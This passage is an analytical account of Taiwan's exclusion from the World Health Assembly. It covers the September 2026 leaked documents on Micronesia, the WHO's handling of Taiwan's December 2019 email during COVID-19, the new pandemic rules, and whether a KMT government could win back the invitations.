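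Taiwan's supporters are also divided between the two routes. The small states that recognise it take the proposal to the Assembly, while larger countries have mostly preferred to appeal to the Director-General or issue statements. Talmon suggests that Germany took the latter approach in 2020 because a formal proposal would have called its own one-China policy into question. FAPA reports that on 21 May 2026, three days after the latest refusal, the Taipei offices of nine countries, including Britain, Japan, Germany and France, jointly supported Taiwan's return as an observer. None of the nine recognises Taiwan or belonged to the group of allies behind the proposal. The Secretariat tells the larger countries that the decision belongs to the Assembly, which keeps the question off its agenda.

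Taiwan might well lose a vote anyway. Its foreign ministry counts more than 50 countries whose governments or parliaments have expressed support, but only governments vote at the Assembly, and 50 is about a quarter of the WHO's membership. Fifty votes could be enough if most members abstained, since abstentions do not count, but 133 members voted against Taiwan in 2004.

### The documents of September 2026

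If objections can block an invitation, it pays to collect them. Documents that surfaced in September 2026 are said to show how Beijing does this. They appeared on a dark-web forum, from which an account called hCharizard reposted them on the social network X. The most detailed description is by 陶 (2026), in *暗網流出外交機密文件！北京賄賂施壓台灣 後謝送480萬禮賓車*, a report in the Taiwanese outlet ETtoday, which calls them confidential papers apparently leaked by Chinese diplomats. They concern the Federated States of Micronesia, a Pacific island country, and give this sequence of events:

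- Between 31 March and 8 April 2026, the Chinese embassy sent Micronesia's government a diplomatic note asking it to sign a joint letter to the WHO.
- On 8 April, Micronesia's health minister signed the letter. It asked Tedros to refuse Taiwan under the one-China principle and to keep any question about Taiwan out of the Assembly's discussions.
- On 10 June, three weeks after the Assembly had turned Taiwan away, the embassy confirmed a grant of 1 million yuan, or about NT$4.8 million. Micronesia's foreign ministry was to spend it on one to three official cars of a Chinese make.
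- On 23 June, the foreign ministry wrote back to accept.

A Taiwanese magazine further claimed on 7 September that Beijing had written the letter, including its arguments, and left foreign officials only to sign it. The broadcaster 三立新聞網 (SET News), which carried the article, described the papers as "suspected" internal documents. According to a companion article, the magazine's copy also came from a dark-web leak, so its report and ETtoday's are probably not independent of each other.

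The people who have vouched for the documents have an interest in their being believed. Huang Chung-yen, an adviser to Taiwan's National Security Council, said their contents matched Taiwanese intelligence, SET News reported on 9 September. His statement carries some weight because his government watches Chinese diplomacy closely, but he did not publish the intelligence. The foreign ministry condemned Beijing over the leak, according to 三立新聞網's *暗網爆中國砸錢收買他國！密謀阻止台灣參與WHA 外交部怒回應*. Chen Kuan-ting, a DPP legislator, was more careful, calling the affair an "international scandal" if the contents were true, according to 劉 (2026), *中國阻台參與WHA密件曝光！動員友邦簽名、重金收買 綠委轟：國際醜聞*.

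Some of the coverage was less cautious. FTV News' *Document leak details China's bribery tactics to oppress Taiwan* (2026) presents the papers as genuine Chinese foreign ministry documents. It also reports that the African Union received 200 million yuan from Beijing on the day in April when Taiwan's president, William Lai, had to cancel a trip to Eswatini. The Chinese text on the same page says only that the African Union wrote to Beijing that day to ask for aid.

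Even if the documents are genuine, they prove less than the headlines suggest. Governments often draft joint letters and ask others to sign them. In 2020 the United States, Germany and six other countries sent Tedros a joint letter asking him to invite Taiwan. A payment in return for a signature would be different. 陶 describes the grant as a reward, which fits the dates, but quotes no passage that connects the cars to the letter. Micronesia might have received the grant anyway, because it recognises Beijing and Beijing has long courted it.

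The letter would be better evidence of how Beijing understands the WHO's rule. Under the strict version of "no mandate", China's objection alone would be enough to block an invitation, and Micronesia's signature would add nothing. Collecting signatures makes sense if Beijing thinks the number of objectors matters, or if it wants the refusal to look like the wish of many members. The signatures would also help the Secretariat, which could then cite disagreement among member states without mentioning China.

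### Why Palestine's place is harder to take away

Palestine also attends the Assembly as an observer against the wishes of powerful governments, but the Director-General does not have to decide each spring whether to invite it or ask whether members still agree. The 1974 resolution on liberation movements covers Palestine because the Arab League recognised the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). When the Director-General invites Palestine, he is therefore carrying out an instruction from the Assembly, which gives him the mandate that Solomon said was missing for Taiwan.

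In 1989 the PLO applied for full WHO membership in Palestine's name. The Assembly postponed the application because the United States threatened to stop funding the WHO, but Palestine kept the observer status it already had. The Assembly gave it additional rights in 2000 and again in 2024. China's objection in 2017, by contrast, kept Taiwan out of the Assembly, because Taiwan's last invitation had expired and Beijing only had to prevent a new one.

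Palestine's opponents would have to propose a new resolution and win a vote to remove it, whereas Beijing could remove Taiwan just by withholding its agreement. A resolution therefore protects an observer if one government changes its mind or a Director-General wants to avoid a dispute. It offers less protection against a hostile majority, because the Assembly could repeal an observer's place by resolution, just as it expelled Taipei's delegation in 1972.

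Palestine could get a resolution because Arab and African support gave it enough votes, which Taiwan has never had. Taiwan's best opportunity was between 2009 and 2016, when Beijing accepted its presence and few other members would have had a reason to object. But Ma's government settled for a yearly invitation letter. If the Assembly had passed a standing resolution in those years, Chan would have had a mandate to invite Taiwan in 2017. Beijing could probably have found the votes to repeal it, but it would have had to ask for them openly, with Taiwan's delegation present.

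## Did Taiwan's exclusion matter during COVID-19?

Taiwan's absence from the World Health Assembly probably changed little about how the pandemic began or how well Taiwan coped with it. In 2020 its supporters claimed that exclusion had delayed a warning to the world, endangered people in Taiwan, and deprived other countries of Taiwan's experience. The evidence for the first two claims is weak. The evidence for the third is stronger, but that problem came from how the WHO handled Taiwanese information year-round, which attending the Assembly had never done much to improve.

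Outbreak reports are confidential and can be sent at any time of year. They go through the system set up under the International Health Regulations (IHR), not through the Assembly. Taiwan kept its contact point in that system after the Assembly invitations stopped.

### The email of 31 December 2019

On 31 December 2019 Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control (CDC) emailed the WHO's IHR contact point about an outbreak in Wuhan, China. The sender cited news reports of "at least seven atypical pneumonia cases". The sender added that Wuhan's health authorities had told the media they believed the cases were "not SARS", but that samples were "still under examination" and "cases have been isolated for treatment". The email did not use the words "human-to-human transmission", but it did ask whether the WHO had "relevant information to share with us".

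Taiwan's government nevertheless described the email as a warning. Focus Taiwan reported that in March 2020 the government confirmed a media report that the WHO had failed to pass on Taiwan's concern about human-to-human transmission. Malay Mail (2020) reported that the United States said on 9 April it was "deeply disturbed that Taiwan's information was withheld", and that the WHO denied the charge the next day. Taiwan published the text of the email on 11 April.

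*The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020), published by Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, explains how Taipei meant the email to be read. The email used the term "atypical pneumonia", which in China commonly refers to SARS, a disease that spreads between people. It also mentioned isolation, from which health professionals could infer a real possibility of contagion. The ministry said it could not state this outright because Taiwan had no cases at the time.

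WHO officials rejected this reading. Tedros said on 20 April that Taiwan had asked for clarification and "nothing else", the Taipei Times reported. At a briefing on 4 May, the WHO lawyer Steven Solomon read the whole email aloud and said it was not a warning. Michael Ryan, who ran the WHO's emergencies programme, said atypical pneumonia is a common diagnosis, with millions of cases a year, mostly bacterial. Both statements are in Rev's *World Health Organization Coronavirus Press Conference Transcript May 4* (2020). Beijing agreed with the WHO and accused Taipei of exploiting the virus to pursue independence, according to the Chinese state media report *Mainland* (CGTN, 2020).

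Ryan's point about how "atypical pneumonia" is used worldwide does not quite answer Taiwan's point about how it is used in China. But the email also said the Wuhan authorities believed the cases were not SARS, so a reader in Geneva could hardly have taken the term as code for SARS. The mention of isolation is better evidence for Taiwan because it suggests that doctors in Wuhan feared the disease was contagious, though not that they had seen it spread.

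Taiwan's actions that day showed more alarm than its email did. According to the ministry, the government began screening passengers on flights from Wuhan before they got off the plane, because it assumed the disease was spreading between people. The email did not state that assumption. It asked for information and included a hint, which Taipei later described as a warning.

### What the WHO knew that day

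The WHO learned of the outbreak from three sources on 31 December, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), an expert review that WHO members had requested. One was Taiwan's email. Another was a machine translation of a Chinese news story that a user had posted on ProMED, an American website that circulates early reports of outbreaks. The third was a public bulletin from Wuhan's health commission describing 27 cases, which the WHO's office in China noticed.

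The US Congressional Research Service's chronology, *COVID-19 and China*, puts the ProMED post at 5:59 a.m. Geneva time. The Wuhan bulletin followed less than an hour later. The chronology gives no time for Taiwan's email, so it is unclear whether the email came before or after them, but Taiwan was relying on Chinese news reports that the WHO was picking up by other means.

Tedros's claim that "the first report came from Wuhan, from China itself" is less well supported. The WHO's timeline from that April (WHO 2020) also began with Wuhan's health commission reporting the cases, but the commission had published a bulletin, which the WHO then found. The Congressional Research Service concludes that China may never have notified the WHO on its own initiative, as the IHR required it to. Taiwan can fairly say that it contacted the WHO directly about the outbreak before Beijing had reported it,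 but not that the WHO would have missed the outbreak without Taiwan.

Under the IHR, the WHO can take up reports from any source, but it must then ask the affected country's government to verify them, and that government has 24 hours to respond. The next steps therefore did not depend on who had written in. The WHO asked China for more information on 1 January, held a technical briefing with Chinese officials on 3 January, and alerted every government through the IHR system on 5 January. China publicly confirmed human-to-human transmission on 20 January.

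The panel thought this was too slow. It said the WHO had warned that the disease might spread between people, but should also have considered telling governments to assume that it did. It blamed the cautious design of the IHR, which would have slowed a warning from a full member just as much. Solomon said others had sent similar emails on the same day. He did not name them, but if he was right, WHO members who asked about Wuhan got no earlier alert than Taiwan did.

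A seat at the Assembly would not have changed how the WHO handled the email. The Assembly had last met in May 2019 and did not meet again until May 2020. The email went through the correct channel, and the WHO replied briefly that it had forwarded the information to expert colleagues. A Taiwanese health minister with years of contacts in Geneva might have telephoned someone and been more direct, but the officials who wrote the email could have done the same.

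The more serious delay was in China. Wuhan doctors suspected person-to-person spread by late December. On 3 January police reprimanded one of them, the eye doctor Li Wenliang, for telling former classmates about "7 confirmed SARS cases". Taiwan's email also mentioned seven cases. If Taiwanese officials had seen Li's message, they left out its most alarming claim, that the cases were confirmed as SARS.

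### Did exclusion harm Taiwan?

Taiwan had one of the lowest death tolls in the world in 2020. DW's *Taiwan rejects WHO claims of racist campaign* (2020) reported 379 cases and five deaths there by 9 April. By 21 October Taiwan had 544 cases, most of them imported, and seven deaths, while the worldwide death toll had passed 1.1 million, according to *Taiwan participation in the WHA*, a letter from the European Parliament's Delegation for Relations with China urging Tedros to let Taiwan take part.

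The record did not last. An outbreak in the spring of 2021 killed several hundred people, and the Omicron variant spread widely in 2022. By March 2023 Taiwan had counted almost 10 million cases and more than 17,000 deaths. Those deaths are hard to connect to Taiwan's exclusion, because by then scientists around the world were publishing what they knew about the virus.

Exclusion was most likely to harm Taiwan in January 2020, when information was scarce, but Taiwan acted five days before the WHO alerted governments. Hong Kong moved almost as fast, and by 1 January both had announced plans to screen travellers, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021). WHO status does not explain their speed, because Hong Kong comes under China's membership and Taiwan had none. Both had been through SARS, which the panel says had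 a lasting effect on the East Asian governments it hit hardest.

Taiwan also got information from Beijing, despite the political freeze. China's CDC answered Taiwan's query on the evening of 31 December with the Wuhan bulletin and said it had sent experts to the city, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare (2019). Two weeks later, Chinese officials received visitors from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau in Wuhan and told them that "limited human-to-human transmission cannot be excluded". Taiwan's experts were there about a week before the WHO's first mission, which arrived on 20 January.

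This channel had weaknesses. Beijing could close it at any time, and the bulletin Taiwan received through it in December reported no obvious spread between people. Taiwan did well partly because its government did not believe this reassurance. The health ministry says it tightened border controls because it could not get confirmation from either the WHO or China.

Doctors' groups have still argued that the risk is real. The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, has backed Taiwan since 2005 and reaffirmed its position in April 2026. Its *Resolution in support of Taiwan's participation in all WHO Health Programs* (2005) warns that late or incomplete information "can impact adversely on the Taiwanese population", but gives no example of this happening. There is no example from COVID-19 comparable to Taiwan's wait for WHO experts during SARS.

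Both sides use Taiwan's success in 2020. Its supporters say that a government which performed so well belongs in the WHO, while its opponents can reply that it did so from outside. The former WHO lawyer Gian Luca Burci told Dupont that "you can argue either way". The low death toll is evidence against the claim that exclusion harmed Taiwan, but it is also a reason to examine the claim that others lost something because of it. Taiwan's campaigners tended to make both claims together.

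### What other countries missed

After one of its senior officials failed to answer an interviewer's question about Taiwan, the WHO described Taiwan's access in *Information sharing on COVID-19* (2020), published on 29 March. It said that Taiwan's contact point could use the Event Information Site, the WHO's secure outbreak database, and that two Taiwanese experts had taken part in a WHO research forum in February. It also said that it sent alerts from its Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) to a separate training network that included Taiwan.

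Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied the next day that this left out the important part. Taiwan could read the database, but the WHO did not put Taiwan's own reports on it or include them in its daily situation reports. So other governments could not learn from the WHO how many cases Taiwan had or what it was doing at its borders. The two experts at the February forum had attended only by video link. Taiwan was not in GOARN, so it got the network's alerts second-hand.

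The two accounts are compatible because the WHO was describing what information Taiwan could receive, while Taipei was complaining mostly about what it could not send. Solomon later pointed out that messages within the IHR system are confidential, which explains why the WHO did not discuss the December email until Taiwan had published it. But confidentiality is a poor reason for leaving Taiwan's case numbers out of public situation reports, since Taiwan wanted them known.

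It is less clear whether Taiwan's exclusion harmed other countries. Taiwan's methods were widely publicized, and its foreign ministry counted more than 450 news reports about them, in over 40 countries, by the end of March. Governments could also copy WHO members that had taken similar measures. The Independent Panel's examples of aggressive containment include South Korea, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and New Zealand.

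The panel called February 2020 "a lost month". The WHO had declared an international emergency on 30 January, but most governments chose to wait and see, partly because they did not appreciate the threat. A Taiwanese entry in the situation reports would have given them one more example to follow, but governments that ignored the WHO's highest alert probably would not have acted on it.

Taiwan's findings from Wuhan might have been more useful. After the January visit, its CDC concluded that the disease could spread between people, while Chinese officials were still saying only that they could not rule this out. If the WHO had sent that conclusion to every government at once, they would have had perhaps a few days' more notice before China confirmed it on 20 January. The gain could easily have been smaller, because a WHO expert had already spoken of "limited" human-to-human transmission at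 a press conference on 14 January.

### The campaign of 2020

The pandemic made Taiwan's exclusion widely debated for the first time since SARS, and ICAO drew early attention to it by blocking critics on Twitter. Jessica Drun, an analyst at the Project 2049 Institute in Washington, criticised the agency there on 22 January for leaving Taiwan out, and three days later found that it had blocked her. ICAO also blocked congressional staff, other analysts and an English teacher in Guangzhou, according to Axios' *UN aviation agency blocks critics of Taiwan policy on Twitter* (2020).

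ICAO's explanations were hard to reconcile. Its communications chief, Anthony Philbin, told Axios that the agency had blocked "some advocates" for deliberately misrepresenting it. But its Twitter account said it had "not blocked anyone for asking anything about anywhere", as Free Malaysia Today's *US criticises UN aviation body’s Twitter actions* (2020) reports.

The State Department objected on 1 February, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote to ICAO soon afterwards. The Council's president, Salvatore Sciacchitano, replied on 11 February. He defended the Twitter blocks as part of the fight against misinformation, but said he had asked for a review of whether the policy matched UN practice. Axios' *In letter to Congress, UN aviation agency justifies Twitter blocks* (2020) describes his reply.

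Many critics suspected Chinese influence because ICAO's secretary-general, Fang Liu, had once worked for China's aviation authority. However, ICAO had also blocked people who criticised its climate policy in March 2019. The agency seems to have been intolerant of criticism in general, which harmed it most when the subject was Taiwan.

On 26 March President Donald Trump signed the US Congress' *Taiwan Allies International Protection and Enhancement Initiative (TAIPEI) Act of 2019* (2020), which Congress had been preparing since before the pandemic. The act was mainly about supporting Taiwan's remaining diplomatic alliances. One section, in the Senate's text printed in the Congressional Record (2019), says that the United States should seek membership for Taiwan wherever statehood is not a requirement, and observer status in "other appropriate international organizations". The WHO is in the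 second group. The section says only what American policy "should be", which avoids the objection President Obama made to the 2013 law on ICAO.

Relations between Taipei and the WHO's leader then broke down in public. On 8 April Tedros said he had endured months of racist abuse and death threats. "This attack came from Taiwan," he said, adding that its foreign ministry had known about the campaign and had not dissociated itself from it. DW reported that he gave no specific examples.

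Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs demanded an apology from Tedros. In *Press Release No. 86*, it also condemned discrimination and said it understood how he felt. President Tsai Ing-wen invited him to visit and see who "the true victims of unfair treatment" were. Tedros may well have received the abuse he described, but he offered no evidence that Taiwan's government was behind it.

On 7 May the United States, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, New Zealand, Britain and Japan asked Tedros to invite Taiwan to that month's Assembly as an observer, according to Global News (2020). None of the eight recognised Taiwan. Their letter called Taiwan's isolation "a serious public health concern" and an obstacle to future work.

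Talmon dismissed the health argument as "a diplomatic smoke screen". The timing partly supports him. He notes that Washington initiated the appeal weeks after the TAIPEI Act became law, and Trump was by then blaming both China and the WHO for the pandemic. Burci called the WHO "collateral damage" in that quarrel. But Germany had spoken up for Taiwan at the 2019 Assembly, before the pandemic, so at least one of the eight had not begun supporting Taiwan merely because of COVID-19.

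Fourteen of the fifteen states that recognised Taiwan put forward the formal proposal; the fifteenth, the Holy See, is not a WHO member. Health Policy Watch's *Member states submit proposal to invite Taiwan to World Health Assembly* shows that most of the sponsors were small states in Central America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Belize, writing in support, called Taiwan "an ideal model for many WHO member states" and asked for it to be included in all WHO meetings and mechanisms as well as the Assembly.

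Tedros did not invite Taiwan, saying that members disagreed and he had no mandate. In May the Assembly met online for the first time, for two days, with an agenda cut down to the pandemic and elections to the WHO's Executive Board. Dupont reported that diplomats had not agreed in advance on how to avoid a vote on the allies' proposal. Burci feared that trying to hold one by video among 194 governments could end in "a catastrophic failure of the Assembly". Members put the proposal off until the session resumed.

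In November 2020, the Assembly kept Taiwan off the agenda, as it had in the three previous years. American senators protested to Tedros that month in a letter published by Senator Rubio's office (2020). Congress later passed *Public Law 117-124* (2022), which required the secretary of state to draw up a strategy for regaining Taiwan's observer status at the WHO.

Taiwan is unlikely to have a stronger public health case for joining the World Health Assembly than it had in 2020. It had contained COVID-19 better than almost anyone else, and several of the world's largest economies were asking for its inclusion. Beijing still objected, and Taiwan remained excluded.

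### Eighteen experts in a year

Beijing says Taiwan has all the access it needs. In May 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it had approved 18 Taiwanese experts for WHO technical activities over the previous year, on subjects such as vaccine development, mental health and digital health. It described Taiwan's exchange of outbreak information with the WHO as "unimpeded" and called the claim of a gap in the world's defences "a politically-driven lie".

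Taiwan's foreign ministry said in a March 2020 statement that between 2009 and 2019 Taiwan applied to attend 187 WHO technical meetings and was invited to 57. By that count, the WHO turned down about 70 percent of the applications.

| Period | Who counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2019 | Taiwan's foreign ministry | Invited to 57 of the 187 technical meetings it applied to attend |
| 2019 | WHO | Taiwanese experts at 8 expert meetings, plus 6 informal technical meetings |
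| Year to May 2026 | China's foreign ministry | 18 experts approved |

These figures cannot settle the argument, because they measure different things. Beijing counts people, several of whom may have gone to the same meeting, and does not say how many applications it refused. Taipei's figure includes refusals, but it is several years old and leaves out meetings for which Taiwan never applied. The Chinese ministry's statement that "the central government has approved the applications" shows that Taiwanese experts still need Beijing's permission, as they did under the 2005 memorandum.

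There is no sign that Taiwan's technical access rose much when it entered the Assembly or collapsed when it left. By Taipei's figure, Taiwan averaged about five invitations a year over those eleven years, much as before 2009, although it held the seat for eight of them. It took part in eight WHO panels and activities in 2011, when it had the seat, and by the WHO's count its experts attended eight expert meetings in 2019, when it did not. These two categories may not match exactly.

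Beijing's description of the outbreak channel is partly right. The December 2019 email reached the WHO on the day Taiwan sent it, and Solomon said in May 2020 that he and a colleague had held conference calls with Taiwan's CDC. But the WMA complains that the WHO does not list Taiwan's contact point on its IHR portal, which makes it harder for other governments to reach Taiwan quickly. The WHO could easily fix this without giving Taiwan a seat or an invitation, but it would have to choose a name for Taiwan in the listing.

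### The new pandemic rules

WHO members amended the IHR in June 2024 without settling Taiwan's place in the rules. The changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. They create a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency", require each party to name a national authority to carry out the rules, and set up a committee of the parties to oversee how the rules work.

Taiwan is not a party, so it has no place on that committee. Its contact point still depends on the arrangement the WHO offered it in 2009. The regulations keep the goal of "universal application", but Taiwan cannot enforce it.

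The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the Assembly adopted in May 2025, could matter more. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens. Under the proposed system, laboratories would quickly hand over samples and genetic sequences of dangerous new pathogens, and countries would get a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Negotiators had still not settled the terms when their eighth meeting ended on 18 September 2026, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026).

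Taiwan is unlikely to be able to sign, because the treaty is for states and regional blocs of states. It would then be unclear whether the WHO would accept samples from Taiwanese laboratories, and under what name, and whether Taiwan could claim vaccines for its own population or would have to get them through Beijing. In 2020 Taiwan needed little from the WHO except information, much of which it could find elsewhere. If the annex makes the WHO a distributor of scarce vaccines, exclusion could harm Taiwan more in the next pandemic than it did in the last.

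## Would a change of government in Taipei bring the invitations back?

A KMT president would probably get Taiwan back into the World Health Assembly, though not before 2029, and might have to say more about "one China" than Ma Ying-jeou did. A return to ICAO is less certain. The next chance for a change of government is the January 2028 presidential election, in which the DPP currently looks stronger.

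### What Cheng Li-wun asked for

The KMT has already raised the subject with Beijing. Cheng Li-wun, who became the party's chair in October 2025 and wants much closer ties with China, met Xi Jinping in Beijing on 10 April 2026. It was the first meeting between the leaders of the KMT and the Chinese Communist Party in about ten years. The Taipei Times reported that Chinese officials made journalists leave partway through her speech, so the full text comes from the KMT.

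Geopolitechs' *The Xi-Cheng Li-wun meeting* translates Cheng's speech and the Chinese account of the meeting. Cheng told Xi that Taiwan had attended the WHA and the ICAO Assembly "on the basis of the 1992 Consensus" and had later lost the opportunity. She said that once the two sides had rebuilt "political mutual trust", they should work to return Taiwan to both assemblies and "explore" a place at Interpol's general assembly. She did not ask for a place at the WHA opening five weeks later, where the DPP's health minister would have represented Taiwan.

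When reporters asked her afterwards how Xi had answered, she said he "welcomed it and responded very positively", according to Focus Taiwan's *Xi's 'shared ancestry' remark 'major expression of goodwill'* (2026).

The Chinese account does not mention the WHA, ICAO, Interpol or any other international body, either in Xi's remarks or in its summary of Cheng's. The closest statement is a general promise to welcome any proposal that helps the "peaceful development" of relations, and in the same passage Xi says the core of that development is recognising that both sides belong to one China. He may have been more encouraging in private, since official summaries leave things out. But Hu Jintao publicly endorsed Taiwan's "reasonable participation" before the 2009 invitation, and the account of Xi's remarks contains nothing comparable.

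On 12 April, as Cheng's trip ended, Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office announced ten measures. None of the ten, as listed in Global Taiwan Institute's *Cheng Li-Wun's Polarizing Trip* (2026), offers Taiwan a place in an international organisation. The measures include regular contact between the two parties, youth exchanges, easier sales of Taiwanese food and fish, and tourism from Shanghai and Fujian. The aviation measure would restore and add direct flights but does not involve ICAO. Huang (2026), in *A new visit, an old playbook*, thinks the package closely mirrors earlier ones.

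A month later Beijing announced that it would not approve Taiwan's attendance at the 2026 WHA. *Taiwan's participation in WHA stopped* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Chen Binhua of the Taiwan Affairs Office blamed the DPP entirely. Because the DPP still held the presidency, the decision offers little evidence of how Beijing would treat a KMT president. It does suggest that the KMT cannot recover the seat while in opposition, even though it controls the legislature with a smaller ally, the Taiwan People's Party (TPP).

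### Why Beijing might agree

The best evidence that the invitations would return is that the WHO invited Taiwan eleven months after Ma took office, without any rule change. Beijing still says the seat rested on the 1992 consensus, and *Mainland official blames DPP stance for Taiwan's absence from WHA* (Li, 2026) reports that Chen Binhua repeated this in May 2026. After ten years of giving this explanation, Beijing would find it awkward to turn away a president who endorsed the consensus. Doing so would also help the DPP, which could tell voters that accepting Beijing's condition had gained Taiwan nothing.

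Beijing has less reason to fear an invitation now than in 2009, when it worried that a later DPP government would inherit the benefit. A DPP government did inherit it in 2016, and Beijing ended the arrangement within a year, so it now knows that it can offer a yearly invitation as a reward and later withdraw it.

A KMT president would also have a mandate that Cheng lacks. *From Ma to Cheng* (Bruyas, 2026) cites an April 2026 poll by the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS in which 66 percent supported resuming official talks between the two governments, but only 39 percent supported Cheng's meeting with Xi. Brookings' *How do Taiwanese feel about the Cheng-Xi meeting?* (2026) found that just under 47 percent viewed the meeting negatively and about 35 percent viewed it positively.

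Even if Beijing were willing, new invitations would take time. The winner of the 2028 election takes office on 20 May, around when that year's WHA meets, so the first realistic WHA invitation would be for 2029. ICAO's next regular Assembly is later in 2028. Ma's government had more than two years to prepare for the 2010 session and still missed it, so a new president could easily miss the 2028 session and have to wait for the next one, normally three years later. The 2013 visit might speed up an ICAO invitation by giving both sides a form of attendance to copy.

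### Why the price may be higher

Beijing now leaves the KMT less room for its own reading of "one China" than it did when Ma was president. In a 2019 speech, Xi used the 1992 consensus interchangeably with the one-China principle and linked it to "one country, two systems", the arrangement that gave Hong Kong some autonomy under Chinese sovereignty. *The KMT Goes to China* (Zhang, 2026) concludes that this in effect equated Taiwan's status with Hong Kong's.

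Cheng has moved towards Xi's version of "One China". Brookings' *Will Taiwanese accept Xi Jinping’s version of ‘One China’?* (2026) reports that she has shifted from the KMT's old slogan, "One China, different interpretations", towards "1992 Consensus, oppose Taiwanese independence", a phrase Xi used seven years earlier. In Beijing she said that in 1992 each side had agreed to state orally "its adherence to the one-China principle", while "reserving differences". "Reserving differences" keeps some of the old ambiguity, but her wording is far from Johnny Chiang's 2016 motion against Beijing's version of the principle.

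Other leading figures in the KMT have been more guarded. Taipei's mayor, Chiang Wan-an, said Cheng was giving "her own opinion" when she proposed a formal framework for peace with Beijing. Lu Shiow-yen, then mayor of Taichung, favoured a larger increase in defence spending than the party's legislators did. Beijing might require either of them to adopt Cheng's wording before it agreed to anything.

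The wording of the invitation could also be a difficulty. If the next one repeated the one-China language of Margaret Chan's 2016 letter, a KMT president would have to defend it every spring, whereas Ma's government had only two weeks left in office when that letter arrived. Beijing might, however, let the WHO drop the language for a friendlier government.

In May 2026 Beijing's officials named only the consensus and the one-China principle as conditions for a seat at the WHA. There is no sign that Beijing would also demand acceptance of "one country, two systems". But if a KMT president endorsed the consensus, Beijing could later present that as agreement to much more.

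### Would Taiwan's voters accept the terms?

Taiwanese people want access to the WHO. In a March 2020 government survey, about 90 percent opposed China's efforts to keep Taiwan out, the Taipei Times reported. But their views on Beijing's terms depend heavily on how pollsters describe those terms.

The table compares the TVBS poll, the Brookings survey of 1,195 voters taken within about a week of Cheng's trip, and a May 2026 poll reported in Focus Taiwan's *Majority reject 'one China principle,' but opposition drops* (2026). The poll in the final row is a decade old, but it asked directly about the WHA. The Taipei Times published its results a week after Chan signed her letter.

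| Poll | Terms | Accept or support | Reject or oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVBS, April 2026 | The 1992 consensus | 46% | 32% |
| Brookings, April 2026 | "1992 Consensus, oppose Taiwanese independence" | 41% | Not given |
| Brookings, April 2026 | "One country, two systems" | 18% | Not given |
| National Development Education Fund, May 2026 | One-China principle as a condition for political talks | 25.8% | 58.0% |
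| Cross-Strait Policy Association, May 2016 | One-China principle as a condition for attending the WHA | 22.3% | 57.4% |

The two percentages in the fourth row seem to be shares of different groups. Domino Theory (2026) explains that the pollster asked this question only of people who supported political talks, 61.6 percent of the sample. If 58 percent of them rejected the principle, the other 42 percent would be about 26 percent of everyone polled, which matches the published figure for acceptance. Supporters of talks are therefore more evenly divided than the headline numbers suggest, but only about a quarter of all respondents said they would accept Beijing's condition.

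Rejection was still well below the 72 to 77 percent recorded in the four surveys from 2019 to 2023. Kelly Yang, a researcher who helped oversee the poll, attributes the fall to doubts about American support under Donald Trump. She tested several other explanations, including the Hong Kong protests and China's military activity around Taiwan, and found no significant effect. The survey has run only nine times since 2015, which is very little data for separating one cause from another. Acceptance was also higher in 2018, at 32.1 percent, so this may not be a lasting trend.

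Brookings found that 47 percent of voters were unclear about what the 1992 consensus means. About 80 percent of KMT-aligned voters backed Cheng's slogan, but fewer than 40 percent backed "one country, two systems". A KMT president could probably win enough support for the consensus as long as it stayed vague, but much of that support could disappear if Beijing insisted on defining it. In another survey from May 2026, 79.7 percent of respondents rejected Beijing's description of Taiwan as a local government or special administrative region, according to the Taipei Times. The DPP government commissioned that survey, but the Brookings results are consistent with it.

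### The DPP's objection

The DPP objects to needing Beijing's permission at all. When Beijing said in May 2026 that it would not approve Taiwan's attendance, foreign ministry official Chang Chih-sha replied that the People's Republic had no right to represent Taiwan in any international organisation (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan condemns China over WHA participation 'non-approval' comments*). On this view, a government that attends because Beijing has agreed is accepting that Beijing could rightfully refuse. The Mainland Affairs Council also rejects the formula behind such a deal, the 1992 consensus, which in February 2026 it called a framework aimed at annexing Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *MAC slams '1992 Consensus' push after CCP, KMT top figures meet*, 2026).

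Later events partly support this argument. Beijing now cites Taiwan's eight years at the WHA as an example of how the one-China principle should work, and Talmon uses them to argue that Beijing's consent is legally required. Neither could have used this example if Taiwan had declined the invitations.

But Beijing also benefits when Taiwan is absent. Chen Binhua said the 2026 exclusion proved once again that the world's commitment to the one-China principle was "unshakable". The DPP has not always treated attendance as a concession, since Tsai Ing-wen's government attended under protest in 2016. A KMT government might also be able to attend under protest, as Ma's did in 2011, if Beijing were still as tolerant as it was then.

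### The local elections and the 2028 race

On 28 November 2026 Taiwan elected 22 mayors and county magistrates. The KMT won 11 of the posts, down from 14 in 2022, while the DPP doubled its total from five to ten. An independent won the remaining post. The DPP received 48.0 percent of the vote and the KMT 46.9 percent.

Two results could still change, according to Sondagio's *Taiwan local elections 2026 results* (2026). The election commission confirmed all the winners on 4 December, but a court recount began that day in Hualien, where the KMT leads an independent by 357 votes. Another starts on 7 December in Yunlin, where the DPP leads the KMT by 173. If only the Yunlin result were reversed, the KMT would have 12 posts and the DPP nine.

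Local results are a poor guide to who will become president. The DPP did well in the 2014 local elections and won the presidency in 2016, but it did badly in the local elections of 2018 and 2022 and still won the presidential elections that followed. The KMT has an advantage in local contests because of patronage networks that date from its one-party rule, according to ASPI's *Making sense of Taiwan's local elections* (2026). China was barely an issue in November's local elections, but ASPI expects it to weigh heavily in the 2028 presidential election. We therefore cannot tell from the November vote whether Taiwan's voters would accept Beijing's terms.

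There are better reasons to think the DPP is ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan's Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (2026) reports that President William Lai's approval rating is above 50 percent, its highest in eighteen months, and cites a forecast that the economy will grow by more than 13 percent. Lai seems almost certain to run again.

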